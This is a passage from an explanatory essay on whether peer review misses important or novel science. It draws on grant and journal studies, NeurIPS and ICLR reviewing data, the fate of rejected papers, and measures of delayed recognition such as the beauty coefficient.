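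In the 49-journal study, Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version of each manuscript to calculate its novelty, so they lost manuscripts that were never published or that they could not trace. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing, and the physics sample keeps only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If very novel manuscripts are especially hard to publish after a rejection, the sample omits many of them, and journals look more welcoming to novelty than they are. Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that the missing papers distort their results severely. For 2,778 *Cell* submissions, they had versions from before and after review, and the novelty of the two versions correlated at 0.75. This eases the concern that review changes a manuscript's novelty, but the comparison can't include unpublished manuscripts.

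More novel papers also took longer to get from submission to acceptance in a study of about 700,000 publications, which the researchers summarized in Information Matters (2022). An editor who likes a novel manuscript may still put it through more rounds of review.

### Proposals promise and papers deliver

The grant and journal results could both be true, because they come from different fields and measure novelty differently. A pair of keywords that has never occurred in PubMed may be a bigger departure from existing work than a rare pair of journals, and the grant penalty fell mainly on the most novel proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues also suggest that novel ideas may be of lower average quality at the proposal stage, and that researchers who don't adjust for this will mistake a penalty on weak work for a penalty on novelty.

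The most interesting difference is that a proposal can only promise results, while a paper has them. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), built a mathematical model of what this does. They assume that scientists value research for how much it changes beliefs. Before an experiment, its value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one seems:

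$$\text{value} = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} (\text{probability of outcome}) \times (\text{value of the change in belief})$$

The applicant and the reviewers may disagree about those probabilities. Suppose a scientist is certain of a claim to which everyone else gives a probability of $r$, and proposes an experiment that would settle it. Gross and Bergstrom use a standard way of scoring forecasts, the squared error, to value changes in belief. If the claim proves true, everyone else's error falls by $(1-r)^2$. If it proves false, their error falls by $r^2$. A grant panel that shares the general view therefore expects the experiment to be worth

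$$r(1-r)^2 + (1-r)r^2 = r(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.1$, the panel's formula gives 0.09. The scientist, who is certain the claim is true, expects 0.81, nine times as much. If the scientist gets funding elsewhere and turns out to be right, the result will be worth 0.81 to a journal. The panel's formula is largest when $r$ is one half, so panels prefer questions on which opinion is evenly divided.

The panel in this example should give unlikely claims a low value, because most of them will be false. It will therefore undervalue the few that are true, even though nobody is prejudiced or confused, and the applicant has no results yet to persuade it. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that reviewing research before anyone has done it inevitably leads to cautious proposals. They expect the same caution with journals that accept studies based on their design, a practice meant to stop scientists from reporting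 only their most striking results.

Scores also depend on what reviewers think they are judging. In another of their examples, 70% of a field is convinced that there is no life on Mars and 30% is equally convinced that there is. Reviewers who ask how much they themselves would learn from a decisive experiment give it a value of zero, because each side expects the result to confirm its view. If they ask how much the whole field would learn, those who expect no life give it 0.3 and those who expect life give it 0.7, for an average of 0.42. In this model, a funder could raise such an experiment's score just by telling reviewers to judge what the whole field would learn.

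This argument explains the difference between grants and journals only if novel proposals tend to make claims that reviewers doubt. That seems plausible, but the model is about surprising claims, and a proposal can have an unusual pair of keywords without making one. The model also assumes that all scientists agree on what a result would imply. Heegner's readers had a finished proof and still did not change their minds, because they could not follow it. Results can persuade sceptics who understand them, and sceptics can often understand a laboratory experiment, but less often a new method in an unfamiliar theory.

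Teplitskiy accepts that his findings may not extend to proposals. In an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, he says novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage at earlier stages, when it is much less certain that they will work.

### Separating risk from novelty

Reviewers may dislike the risk of failure in novel proposals but be happy with novelty that looks safe. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), tested how reviewers respond to risk with 605 people who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or in its style. Each participant read and scored two invented summaries of grant proposals. One summary described an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses. The other described a proposal with risky methods, a less experienced lead scientist, or both. These flawed versions all described the importance and originality of the research in the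 same words.

Most participants gave the flawed proposal a worse score: 65% when the weakness was the scientist, 79% when it was the methods, and 88% when it was both. Gallo and Schmaling report that risks predicted the overall score better than strengths did, and that strengths counted for less once a risk was present. In the flawless proposal, each point worse that a participant scored innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by about 2.2. When the methods were risky, the multiplier was about 0.85, so innovation no longer made much difference. The multiplier for significance fell clearly only when both the methods and the scientist were risky, from about 3.5 to 1.8.

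This bears more directly on missed importance than a novelty penalty does, since reviewers who recognised a project's significance gave that significance less weight. However, Gallo and Schmaling varied only the risks, not the strengths, so they can't say how much a more important project would have raised the scores. They also described the risks more specifically. They wrote of "high potential for translational impact" without saying what the impact would be, but explained that side effects in the first part of the study could prevent the rest. They acknowledge that reviewers may simply have responded to the more specific information. Fewer than one in twelve of the people they invited completed the survey.

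Real funding decisions show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015, and asked which grants won renewal. They measured risk in four ways from the research that each grant had produced. The riskiest tenth won renewal less often than the safest tenth on every measure:

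| Measure of risk | Drop in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Papers that were either great successes or failures | 9.5 |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 |
| A change of direction by the scientist | 6.9 |
| A topic far from what others in the field studied | 4.0 |

Grants for more novel research, however, were renewed at a higher rate. So the NIH's reviewers did not object to new ideas as such, at least from scientists they had already funded. But Azoulay and Greenblatt report in their abstract that the penalty for risk tended to be sharper for more novel research.

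Some penalty for risk may be reasonable, because a public funder has to show steady results, but Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large. Among the grants that were renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if risky projects had to meet a higher standard. This evidence is only suggestive, because a high average among renewed grants doesn't show whether the best of those denied renewal deserved the money.

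Averaging reviewers' scores may disadvantage risky ideas more than novel ones. The economics paper *Choose Your Moments* argues that funders who average scores disadvantage novel ideas, because such ideas rarely please every reviewer. But neither Boudreau's evaluators nor the journal reviewers disagreed more about novel work, while Gallo and Schmaling's participants did disagree more about risky proposals. When *Choose Your Moments* asked biomedical researchers to choose between proposals themselves, they tended to prefer those that had divided the reviewers.

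### Do review scores detect what changes a field?

Authors can, in principle, help reviewers by pointing out what is new. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. Highly innovative papers received more positive evaluations when their authors used more promotional language. For moderately innovative papers, promotional language was associated with more disagreement among reviewers about novelty. This fits the idea that reviewers sometimes need to be told what is new about a paper. But authors may also promote their better papers more confidently, and the sample included only accepted papers.

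Records from the machine learning conference ICLR avoid that last problem because ICLR also publishes the scores of rejected submissions. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to test whether reviewers had given higher scores to those that later redirected research. This effect on later research is a closer measure of significance than any count of unusual combinations.

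Huang's preferred measure uses the network of citations between ICLR papers. An algorithm follows many random paths through the network and gives each paper two positions, one based on the work it draws on and one based on the work that draws on it. A large distance between the two means that later work went in a new direction instead of continuing an existing line of research. Given one of the most cited 2% of papers and one from the rest, the measure ranked the highly cited paper higher 83% of the time.

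Review scores were essentially unrelated to this measure of disruption. The correlation was at most 0.005 in either direction, no larger than chance would typically produce with about 22,000 papers. Accepted and rejected submissions were also about equally disruptive on average. Reviewers showed no sign of penalizing papers that would change the field, or of recognizing them.

The disruptiveness measure also has limits. It places one winner of the conference's best paper award, on a method for generating images, at the 26th percentile, because the research that followed stayed close to the research before it. The measure excludes citations from outside ICLR, and recent papers have had little time to change the direction of research. About 38% of submissions have no disruptiveness score, and those that Huang could not match to a citation record were mostly rejected papers that nobody had reposted.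 As with the 49 journals, the study therefore has the least data on rejected work that disappeared.

If the result holds, reviewers would reject many important papers even without any bias against new ideas. ICLR accepts between 26% and 33% of submissions. A panel whose scores don't predict which papers will redirect research would reject about seven in ten of the papers that will, the same share as for other submissions.

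## What became of rejected papers

Conference and journal records usually don't show what happened to a paper after it was rejected. Some researchers have traced papers one at a time from lists of rejected manuscripts, searching for later publications with a similar title and the same corresponding author. They then compare the citations of those publications with those of accepted papers. Because citations measure importance only roughly, a rejected paper that became one of the most cited of its year is about as close as anyone can get to observing a false negative.

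### The fourteen most cited papers

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. Siler's team found 757 of the rejected manuscripts in other journals. The remaining 189 had disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

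On average, the journals chose well. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the 62 accepted papers drew more citations than the 757 that appeared elsewhere. Rejected papers that editors had sent out for review also drew more citations than those they had rejected without review. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review, and accepted the fifteenth.

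Siler's team suggested that gatekeepers have trouble with exceptional or unconventional work, but the numbers are weak evidence for that. If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 eventually published, they would on average have accepted about one of the top 15, as they in fact did. Editors rejected 12 of the top 15 without review, which is close to the rate of about three-quarters for all submissions. The journals showed no ability to recognise the papers that later did best, but they didn't single them out for rejection either.

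A journal with some ability to predict citations would have caught more, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. Suppose that reviewers' scores and eventual citations both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. A journal that accepted the 62 best-scoring papers out of 819 would then catch three or four of the 15 most cited. About one time in ten, it would catch one or none. Even with a correlation of 0.55, it would reject more than half of them. A journal with room for so few papers will reject most of the eventual top ones unless its judgment is extraordinarily good.

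Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes. Theodora Bloom, the executive editor of *The BMJ*, replied to the study on the journal's blog. Her post, *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014), explains that the journal's research editors look for effects on clinical practice and broad interest, not future citations. A laboratory method that thousands of biologists will cite may be a poor choice for a journal that family doctors read. Bloom also separates two jobs that complaints about peer review tend to merge. Specialist reviewers check whether the work was done properly, while editors choose what is interesting or important enough to print. So if it was a mistake to reject any of the 12 papers that never reached a reviewer, the mistake was the editors'.

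### Telling bad from good and good from great

The best-known evidence about reviewers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

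Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked how often other researchers had cited the conference's submissions. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the conference's reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

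A quality score also covers rigour and clarity, but the conference separately asked reviewers whether each paper might have a major impact or would probably have little, however well executed it was. Among accepted papers, the answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with later citations. The two committees barely agreed with each other on this question, with a correlation of 0.27.

The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations. If so, reviewers who seem skilled at spotting influential papers are partly responding to good exposition, and a paper as terse as Heegner's would not have benefited from that.

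Smaller studies have found similar results. *What does peer review know?*, Clancy's survey of the research, describes how Siler's team compared review scores with citations for 89 rejected medical papers and 40 accepted ones. The correlation was positive but weak among the rejected papers, and too weak to distinguish from noise among the accepted ones. Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant relationship among 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. Its reviewers seldom discussed the choice of topic, which came up in about 20% of their positive comments and 6% of their negative ones. But a modest relationship can easily go undetected in samples this small. With 167 papers, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time.

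### A statistical objection

In all of these comparisons, the accepted papers have similar scores because they were chosen for scoring high, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, think this "restricted range effect" is the likely reason for the near-zero correlation at NeurIPS.

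A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose sixteen papers are scored from 1 to 8, with two papers at each score. Papers with a score of 1 get an average of 15 citations, and each extra point adds an average of five. In each pair, one paper gets ten citations more than the average for its score by luck, and the other gets ten fewer. The correlation between score and citations is 0.75 across all sixteen papers. If a conference accepts the four papers that scored 7 or 8, the correlation is 0.65 among the rejected papers and only 0.24 among the accepted ones. The scores are just as informative at the top as at the bottom, since a point adds the same number of citations throughout the range. But the accepted papers' scores differ by at most one point, so luck accounts for most of the differences in their citations.

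For bell-shaped data there is a formula for the shrinkage. If $R$ is the correlation over all submissions, and $u$ is the standard deviation of scores within a group divided by the standard deviation over all submissions, then the correlation within the group is

$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}}$$

NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2014. If it had simply taken the highest scores, $u$ would have been about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones. An overall correlation of 0.3 would then produce the 0.22 that Cortes and Lawrence found among rejected papers, and the formula gives the figure to expect among accepted papers if reviewers saw equally well at every level:

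| Group | Spread of scores, $u$ | Expected correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 1 | 0.30 | not reported |
| Rejected papers | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Accepted papers | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

So the narrow range explains somewhat less than half of the drop in correlation from 0.22 to 0.05. Chance could explain the rest, but this is unlikely. If reviewers were equally perceptive throughout, a shortfall at least this large would occur only about one time in thirty, given the uncertainty in both observed correlations.

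The calculation is rough, and its simplifications have opposing effects. The committees also discussed papers before deciding, so accepted papers probably had a wider range of scores than a strict cut-off would leave. That would make the shortfall harder to explain away. But rejected papers with better scores may have been published in better venues, which may have brought them readers. The 0.22 would then partly reflect the venue rather than the reviewers' insight. This could not have happened with the accepted papers, which all appeared at the same conference.

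A better test would compare slopes, the number of extra citations that go with each extra point of score, because restricting the range of scores doesn't flatten a slope the way it shrinks a correlation. The NeurIPS figures fit the claim that reviewers tell bad papers from good ones better than good from great, but they don't rule out that reviewers are equally imprecise at every level of quality.

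### Larger samples at the top

Reviewers' judgments look better in larger samples. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) studied about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals. Economists often post drafts long before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could count citations to rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Clancy reports that papers with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to end up among the 2% most cited. Among rejected papers, those with better reviews also drew more citations. Economics reviewers therefore detect something about the very best papers, though a paper they recommend may still have only a small chance of becoming one of the most cited.

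The good-from-great pattern did not hold in a study of NIH grants. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 100,000 projects that the NIH had funded. All had already passed review, so their scores covered a restricted range. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reports that even within this range, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications.

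Clancy notes that the correlation mostly remained when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, institutions and careers. This suggests that it did not arise simply because reviewers favour established scientists, who would have done well anyway. The scores were also most informative at the top. The difference in citations between the best-scoring proposals and those at the 20th percentile was much larger than that between the 20th and the 40th. A reanalysis by other researchers found that the scores predicted nothing outside the top few percent, which contradicts the good-from-great pattern even more directly.

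The reviewers' foresight was still modest. According to Clancy, a top-scoring project was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a paper in the most cited 0.1%. Clancy would have expected a difference closer to tenfold if reviewers could predict such papers well.

The NIH also once used $1.7 billion from a 2009 US stimulus law to fund projects that it would normally have turned down, which made it possible to see what they would produce. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared these projects with those funded by ordinary grants. An ordinary grant had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers in the comparison, against 4% for a stimulus grant. The reviewers had ranked the two groups in the right order, but the projects that would normally have gone unfunded still produced such papers at more than half the rate of the others.

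### Rejected papers in ecology and social simulation

The strongest defence of journals comes from ecology. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed researchers who had published in 146 journals and obtained usable publication histories for 10,580 manuscripts. About 65% had appeared in the first journal they were submitted to. The others had been rejected at least once, and on average they received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them.

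That figure probably makes rejected papers look weaker than they were. Authors were more likely to answer the survey if their paper had fewer citations than the median for its journal, so the surveyed papers would tend to fall below the median whether or not they had been rejected. To avoid this problem, Paine and Fox also compared rejected papers with other surveyed papers in the same journal that had been accepted on their first submission. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to its recent articles) received 16% fewer citations than papers that had not been rejected. Those that moved to a much less prominent journal received 3% more.

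Paine and Fox found few clear mistakes. Only 3.8% of rejected papers that moved to a less prominent journal later beat the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Papers that later reached the top tenth by that journal's standards were 23% as likely as ordinary papers to have been rejected by an editor without review, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. These ecology editors, unlike those at the three medical journals, seem to have been good at spotting future successes.

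But these measures compare rejected papers with the rejecting journal's own articles, and about 78% of rejected manuscripts moved to a journal with a lower impact factor, where fewer people would read them. Rejected papers were somewhat weaker on the whole, but when Paine and Fox judged them by the standards of their new journals, 9.2% reached the top tenth, close to the 10% expected of any group of papers there.

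The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (*JASSS*) also seems to have lost little by rejecting papers. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) traced 183 of the 456 manuscripts that the journal rejected between 1997 and 2011. Those that became articles in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for articles in *JASSS*. Only 11 would have made the journal's yearly lists of its ten most cited articles, which had about 140 places in total over that period.

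The contrast with the medical journals is partly due to selectivity. *JASSS* rejected fewer than half of its submissions in those years, while the medical journals rejected 94%. A journal that accepts most of its submissions has fewer chances to reject a paper that later succeeds.

### Revision, prestige and second chances

Citations to a rejected paper refer to the version that was eventually published, which may be better than the one the first journal saw. Casnici and colleagues found that papers rejected by *JASSS* tended to end up in journals with higher impact factors if their reviewer reports were longer, with a correlation of 0.46. They take this as a sign that reviews improve even rejected papers, although reviewers may also write more about papers that interest them.

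Evidence from other fields is mixed on how much rejected papers change before they are published elsewhere. Among 101 papers that a dermatology journal had rejected, 82% included at least one change that its reviewers had suggested. But 94% of about 1,000 manuscripts that a leading chemistry journal had rejected appeared elsewhere more or less unchanged. Some of the dermatology journal's apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable rejections of papers that improved later, but revision can't account for many of the chemistry journal's.

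The extra citations that a famous journal's name brings have the opposite effect on the comparison. They probably make the averages from the medical journals, *JASSS* and ecology look somewhat more reassuring than they should. The 14 medical papers are more impressive because they outdid the accepted papers without that help.

These studies provide little information about the papers that disappeared. Siler's team lost track of 189 medical manuscripts, Cortes and Lawrence of 584 conference submissions, and Casnici and colleagues of 273 papers. Many were probably weak, but they would include any paper with an important idea that its author abandoned after a rejection.

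Rejection mostly delayed the papers that reached print. Clancy reports that none of the highly cited papers that the medical journals rejected took more than 500 days from submission to publication elsewhere. In ecology, Paine and Fox found that each rejection added an average of 234 days.

How much a second attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, because consistent ones may always affect the same kind of paper. Suppose an important paper has a 23% chance at each journal, about the same as a top paper in the medical example with a correlation of 0.3. If the decisions are independent, five attempts give it a 73% chance of acceptance somewhere. If every journal's reviewers share the same blind spot, the fifth journal will probably reject it just as the first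 did. Few authors would learn how a fifth attempt turns out, because only 3.4% of the manuscripts in the ecology survey had been rejected four or more times.

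## Papers recognised decades late

Most of the rejected papers that later did well were delayed by a year or two before another journal published them. Some papers are published but go unused across their whole field for ten, fifty or even a hundred years, until researchers suddenly start using them. A late burst of citations can mean that researchers had missed the paper's importance, or that the paper had little importance until something else changed.

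### Premature discoveries

In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent tried to explain such delays. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, he called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps.

In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that genes in bacteria are made of DNA. Geneticists knew the result and discussed it widely, but did not build on it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention, and that essayist doubted that the DNA was pure.

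According to Stent, the obstacle was a mistaken belief about chemistry. Most scientists thought that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, and a molecule that repetitive could not carry hereditary information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ from one organism to another. Two years later, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Up to a fifth of the protein could still have entered, but the result convinced geneticists almost immediately, because they could now imagine how DNA might carry hereditary information.

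Stent did not think that open-mindedness would have prevented such delays. He quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces drew ridicule around 1916 because it seemed to contradict new findings about electrical forces. Polanyi thought this mistake was unavoidable. He argued that science needs a prevailing view of how things work, and that scientists have to presume that evidence against it is wrong.

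Stent's account of memory research shows why it is useful to presume against claims that don't fit existing knowledge. In the 1960s some psychologists claimed that they could transfer a memory from a trained animal to an untrained one by injecting an extract of the first animal's tissue. Few neurophysiologists checked, since nothing known about the brain made the claim plausible, and the experiments proved hard to repeat. Scientists neglected Avery's discovery out of the same habit. Prematurity explains why they overlooked correct work, but it doesn't help an evaluator to recognise such work at the time.

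### From delayed recognition to sleeping beauties

Eugene Garfield used his Science Citation Index to measure delayed recognition, which had previously been discussed through anecdotes. In *More Delayed Recognition*, Garfield (1990) described it as significant research that scientists underappreciate at first and regard highly years later. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, report that in 1990 he also proposed a numerical test, which requires a paper to have at most ten citations ten years after publication and ten times as many after twenty years.

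The name that caught on came from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*. He described a sleeping beauty by three measurements:

- the length of the sleep, for which he tried periods of five to ten years
- its depth, with at most one citation a year on average counting as deep sleep and one to two a year as less deep
- the strength of the awakening, or the number of citations in the next four years

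The first paper to draw attention to a sleeping beauty is called its "prince". Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which nobody but its author cited for ten years and which then drew 64 citations in four. The prince was a paper by Joseph Polchinski, who had found the same phenomenon independently in 1995. A colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had written it at their institute in Santa Barbara. If the colleague had forgotten it, the paper might still be unrecognised, and no count of sleeping beauties would include it.

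Mir and Ausloos found that other researchers cited Garfield's first paper on delayed recognition, from 1980, only ten times in its first 25 years, and then 20 times between 2007 and 2010. They call it a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, though the lowest class van Raan counted in 2004 started at 21 citations in four years. The paper fails Garfield's own test because he cited it too often himself in its first decade.

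### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure that did not require anyone to decide in advance how long a sleep must last. Their beauty coefficient, $B$, compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{m} \frac{L_t - c_t}{\max(1,\, c_t)} \qquad \text{where} \qquad L_t = c_0 + \frac{t}{m}\,(c_m - c_0)$$

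Here $t$ is the paper's age in years, starting from 0 in the year of publication, and $c_t$ is the number of citations it receives at that age. The paper receives the most citations at age $m$. $L_t$ is the height of the straight line at age $t$, so the numerator is how far that year's citations fall below the line. The denominator is the year's citations, or 1 if there were none, so a shortfall counts for less in years when the paper received more citations. The coefficient is the sum of these terms up to age $m$.

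Four hypothetical papers each receive no citations in their year of publication and peak at 20 citations in year 10. For each paper, a straight line between those two points rises by two citations a year.

| Citations before the peak | Sum of the yearly terms | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 18 | 90 |
| One a year from year 1 | 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 17 | 81 |
| Two a year from year 1 | 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 8 | 36 |
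| Two more each year | 0 + 0 + 0 + … + 0 | 0 |

A second citation in a year lowers the coefficient far more than the first, because it doubles the denominator. The coefficient is zero for a paper that peaks in its year of publication, and negative for one whose citations stay above the line. If a paper has no citations before its peak, the formula simplifies to $c_m(m - 1)/2$. Such a paper would score 390 with a peak of 20 citations in year 40, and 900 with a peak of 200 in year 10. A high value can therefore reflect a very long sleep, a very strong awakening, or some of each.

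Ke and colleagues calculated $B$ for 22.4 million papers from all fields, published over more than a century. Most had low values, and the number of papers fell smoothly as $B$ rose, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. In a second set, of about 385,000 physics papers, the upper part of the distribution followed a power law in which doubling the minimum $B$ leaves roughly 40% of the papers. The number of sleeping beauties therefore depends on the cut-off chosen.

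They also tested whether simple models of citation could produce such long delays in the physics papers. One model shuffled the citations at random, while keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. Its highest coefficient was 30, while a real paper from 1951 on magnetic compounds scored 1,722. In the other model, papers gained new citations in proportion to those they already had, which also produced a much narrower range of coefficients than the real one. The long delays therefore need some further explanation, such as a change in what scientists wanted to know.

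Recognition often came from outside the field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Papers with lower coefficients received a much smaller share from other disciplines.

*Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* (Miura, Asatani and Sakata, 2021) reached a somewhat different result. It defined each sleeper's prince as the paper that later authors most often cited together with the sleeper, among those published within five years of the awakening. The sleepers and princes with the greatest impact tended to belong to the same field, though such pairs were still more likely than ordinary citations to connect separate fields. Both findings can hold if someone in the same field often rediscovers a paper and other disciplines then supply most of its new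 readers.

### Pearson, Einstein and graphite oxide

Each of the fifteen papers with the highest coefficients went largely uncited for at least 46 years. Three of them were overlooked for very different reasons.

In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published a method for finding the line or plane that passes closest to a cloud of points. This method is the geometric core of principal component analysis, a standard way to condense many measurements into a few. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 2002 and give it a coefficient of 3,978. But Harold Hotelling developed the technique independently in the 1930s, and researchers used it for decades, mostly without citing Pearson. The 2002 date therefore reflects when people began to cite the paper, long after they began to use the idea.

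Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics could not be a complete description of nature. They considered two particles that have interacted and moved apart, so that measuring one reveals something definite about the other. The paper has a beauty coefficient of 2,258, and its citations began to rise sharply in 1994. Physicists knew of it from the start, and Niels Bohr published a reply within months, but for decades few had a reason to cite it in their own research. Einstein was the most famous physicist alive, so a lack of reputation cannot explain the delay. Ke and colleagues also conclude that a subject can be premature even when its authors have a strong reputation.

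William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958. Citations to the paper took off in 2007, and its coefficient of 10,769 is the second highest of all. In the early 2000s Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov had learned to isolate graphene, a single layer of graphite, which prompted a surge of research. Graphite oxide separates easily into single layers that chemists can convert into a form of graphene, so an old recipe for an unremarkable material became the starting point for thousands of experiments. It is hard to see what should have alerted a chemist in 1958 to the paper's importance.

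### How rare they are

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, argued that papers like these are so rare that they hardly matter statistically. Of about 450,000 papers published in 1980, 60 were neglected at first and heavily cited later, or 1.3 in 10,000. These figures come from *Better Late Than Never*, by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, which counted a paper if it had at most one citation in its first three years but, by 2000, had at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. When the researchers instead defined neglect as at most two citations in the first five years, only 16 papers qualified.

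Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, compared each paper's citations in every year with the average for cited papers in its field, because some fields cite much more than others. They classed a paper as delayed if its citations stayed below 0.4 times that average until shortly before a late peak and exceeded 1.6 times the average at the peak. They found 315 such papers among nearly 5.4 million.

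*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found 5,247 papers from 1980 to 2007 that had at most one citation a year for five years, then at least five a year for the next five.

| Study | Found | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and colleagues, all fields | 315 | 0.6 |
| Glänzel and Garfield, all fields | 60 | 1.3 |
| Van Raan in 2004, all fields | 100 to 1,000 a year | 1 to 10 |
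| Miura and colleagues, all fields | 36,847 | 5 |
| Van Raan and Winnink, medicine | 5,247 | 8 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Miura's definition fixes the rate at 5 in 10,000 whatever the data look like, because the researchers took the 5% of papers with the most citations for their field and year, and then the 1% of those with the highest $B$. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2021), in *Delayed Recognition*, point out that the coefficient has no adjustable settings, but anyone who uses it to count sleeping beauties must still choose a cut-off.

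Small changes in a definition can make a large difference. From his 2004 counts, van Raan estimated that the number of sleepers, $N$, depends on the length of the sleep $s$, the citations during it $c_s$, and the citations after waking $c_w$ roughly as

$$N \propto s^{-2.7}\, c_s^{2.5}\, c_w^{-6.6}$$

Under this formula, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of papers by about 6.5, and doubling the strength of the awakening divides it by almost 100. His later counts for physics show a less extreme drop, but still a steep one. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, counted papers from 1980 onwards with at most one citation a year while asleep, and averaged their citations over the ten years after waking:

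| Minimum citations a year after waking | Slept five years | Slept ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,801 | 389 |
| 10 | 204 | 41 |
| 20 | 26 | 7 |
| 50 | 4 | 0 |

The length of the observation period also affects how many late-recognised papers a study finds. Glänzel and Garfield tracked their papers for 21 years. None of the top fifteen papers on Ke's list would have been recognised in that time.

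"Rare" and "not exceptional" are therefore answers to different questions. Glänzel and Garfield asked whether citation counts from the first few years misjudge many scientists. These counts probably don't misjudge a typical paper. Glänzel and colleagues report that of the 1980 papers with no citations in their first five years, only 0.3% had more than 15 by 2000, compared with a quarter of all papers. Ke and colleagues asked whether sleeping beauties are a separate kind of paper, and found that they are the far end of a continuous range. The top 1% of the 22 million papers is still more than 200,000 papers, and the cut-off for that group is only about 33. The group would include the paper in the earlier example with two citations a year before its peak.

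Neither view gives the share of important papers that scientists recognised late, but the medical study permits a rough estimate. Of the medical papers published in 2000, 343 slept for five years by the definition above, and 57% of those ended up in the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers. About 200 of the 29,000 papers in that tenth, or 0.7%, were therefore sleepers. Delayed recognition was about six times as common among those papers as among all medical papers.

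### Papers that never woke

All of these counts leave out papers whose importance nobody has discovered yet. Ke and colleagues excluded every paper without a citation, which removed nearly 13 million of the 35 million in their main database. Glänzel and colleagues found that 21.5% of the papers from 1980, about 97,000, had no citation by the end of 2000. Most of these probably deserved little attention, but if one in 1,000 contained something important, that would be about 97 papers, more than the 60 known cases of delayed recognition from that year.

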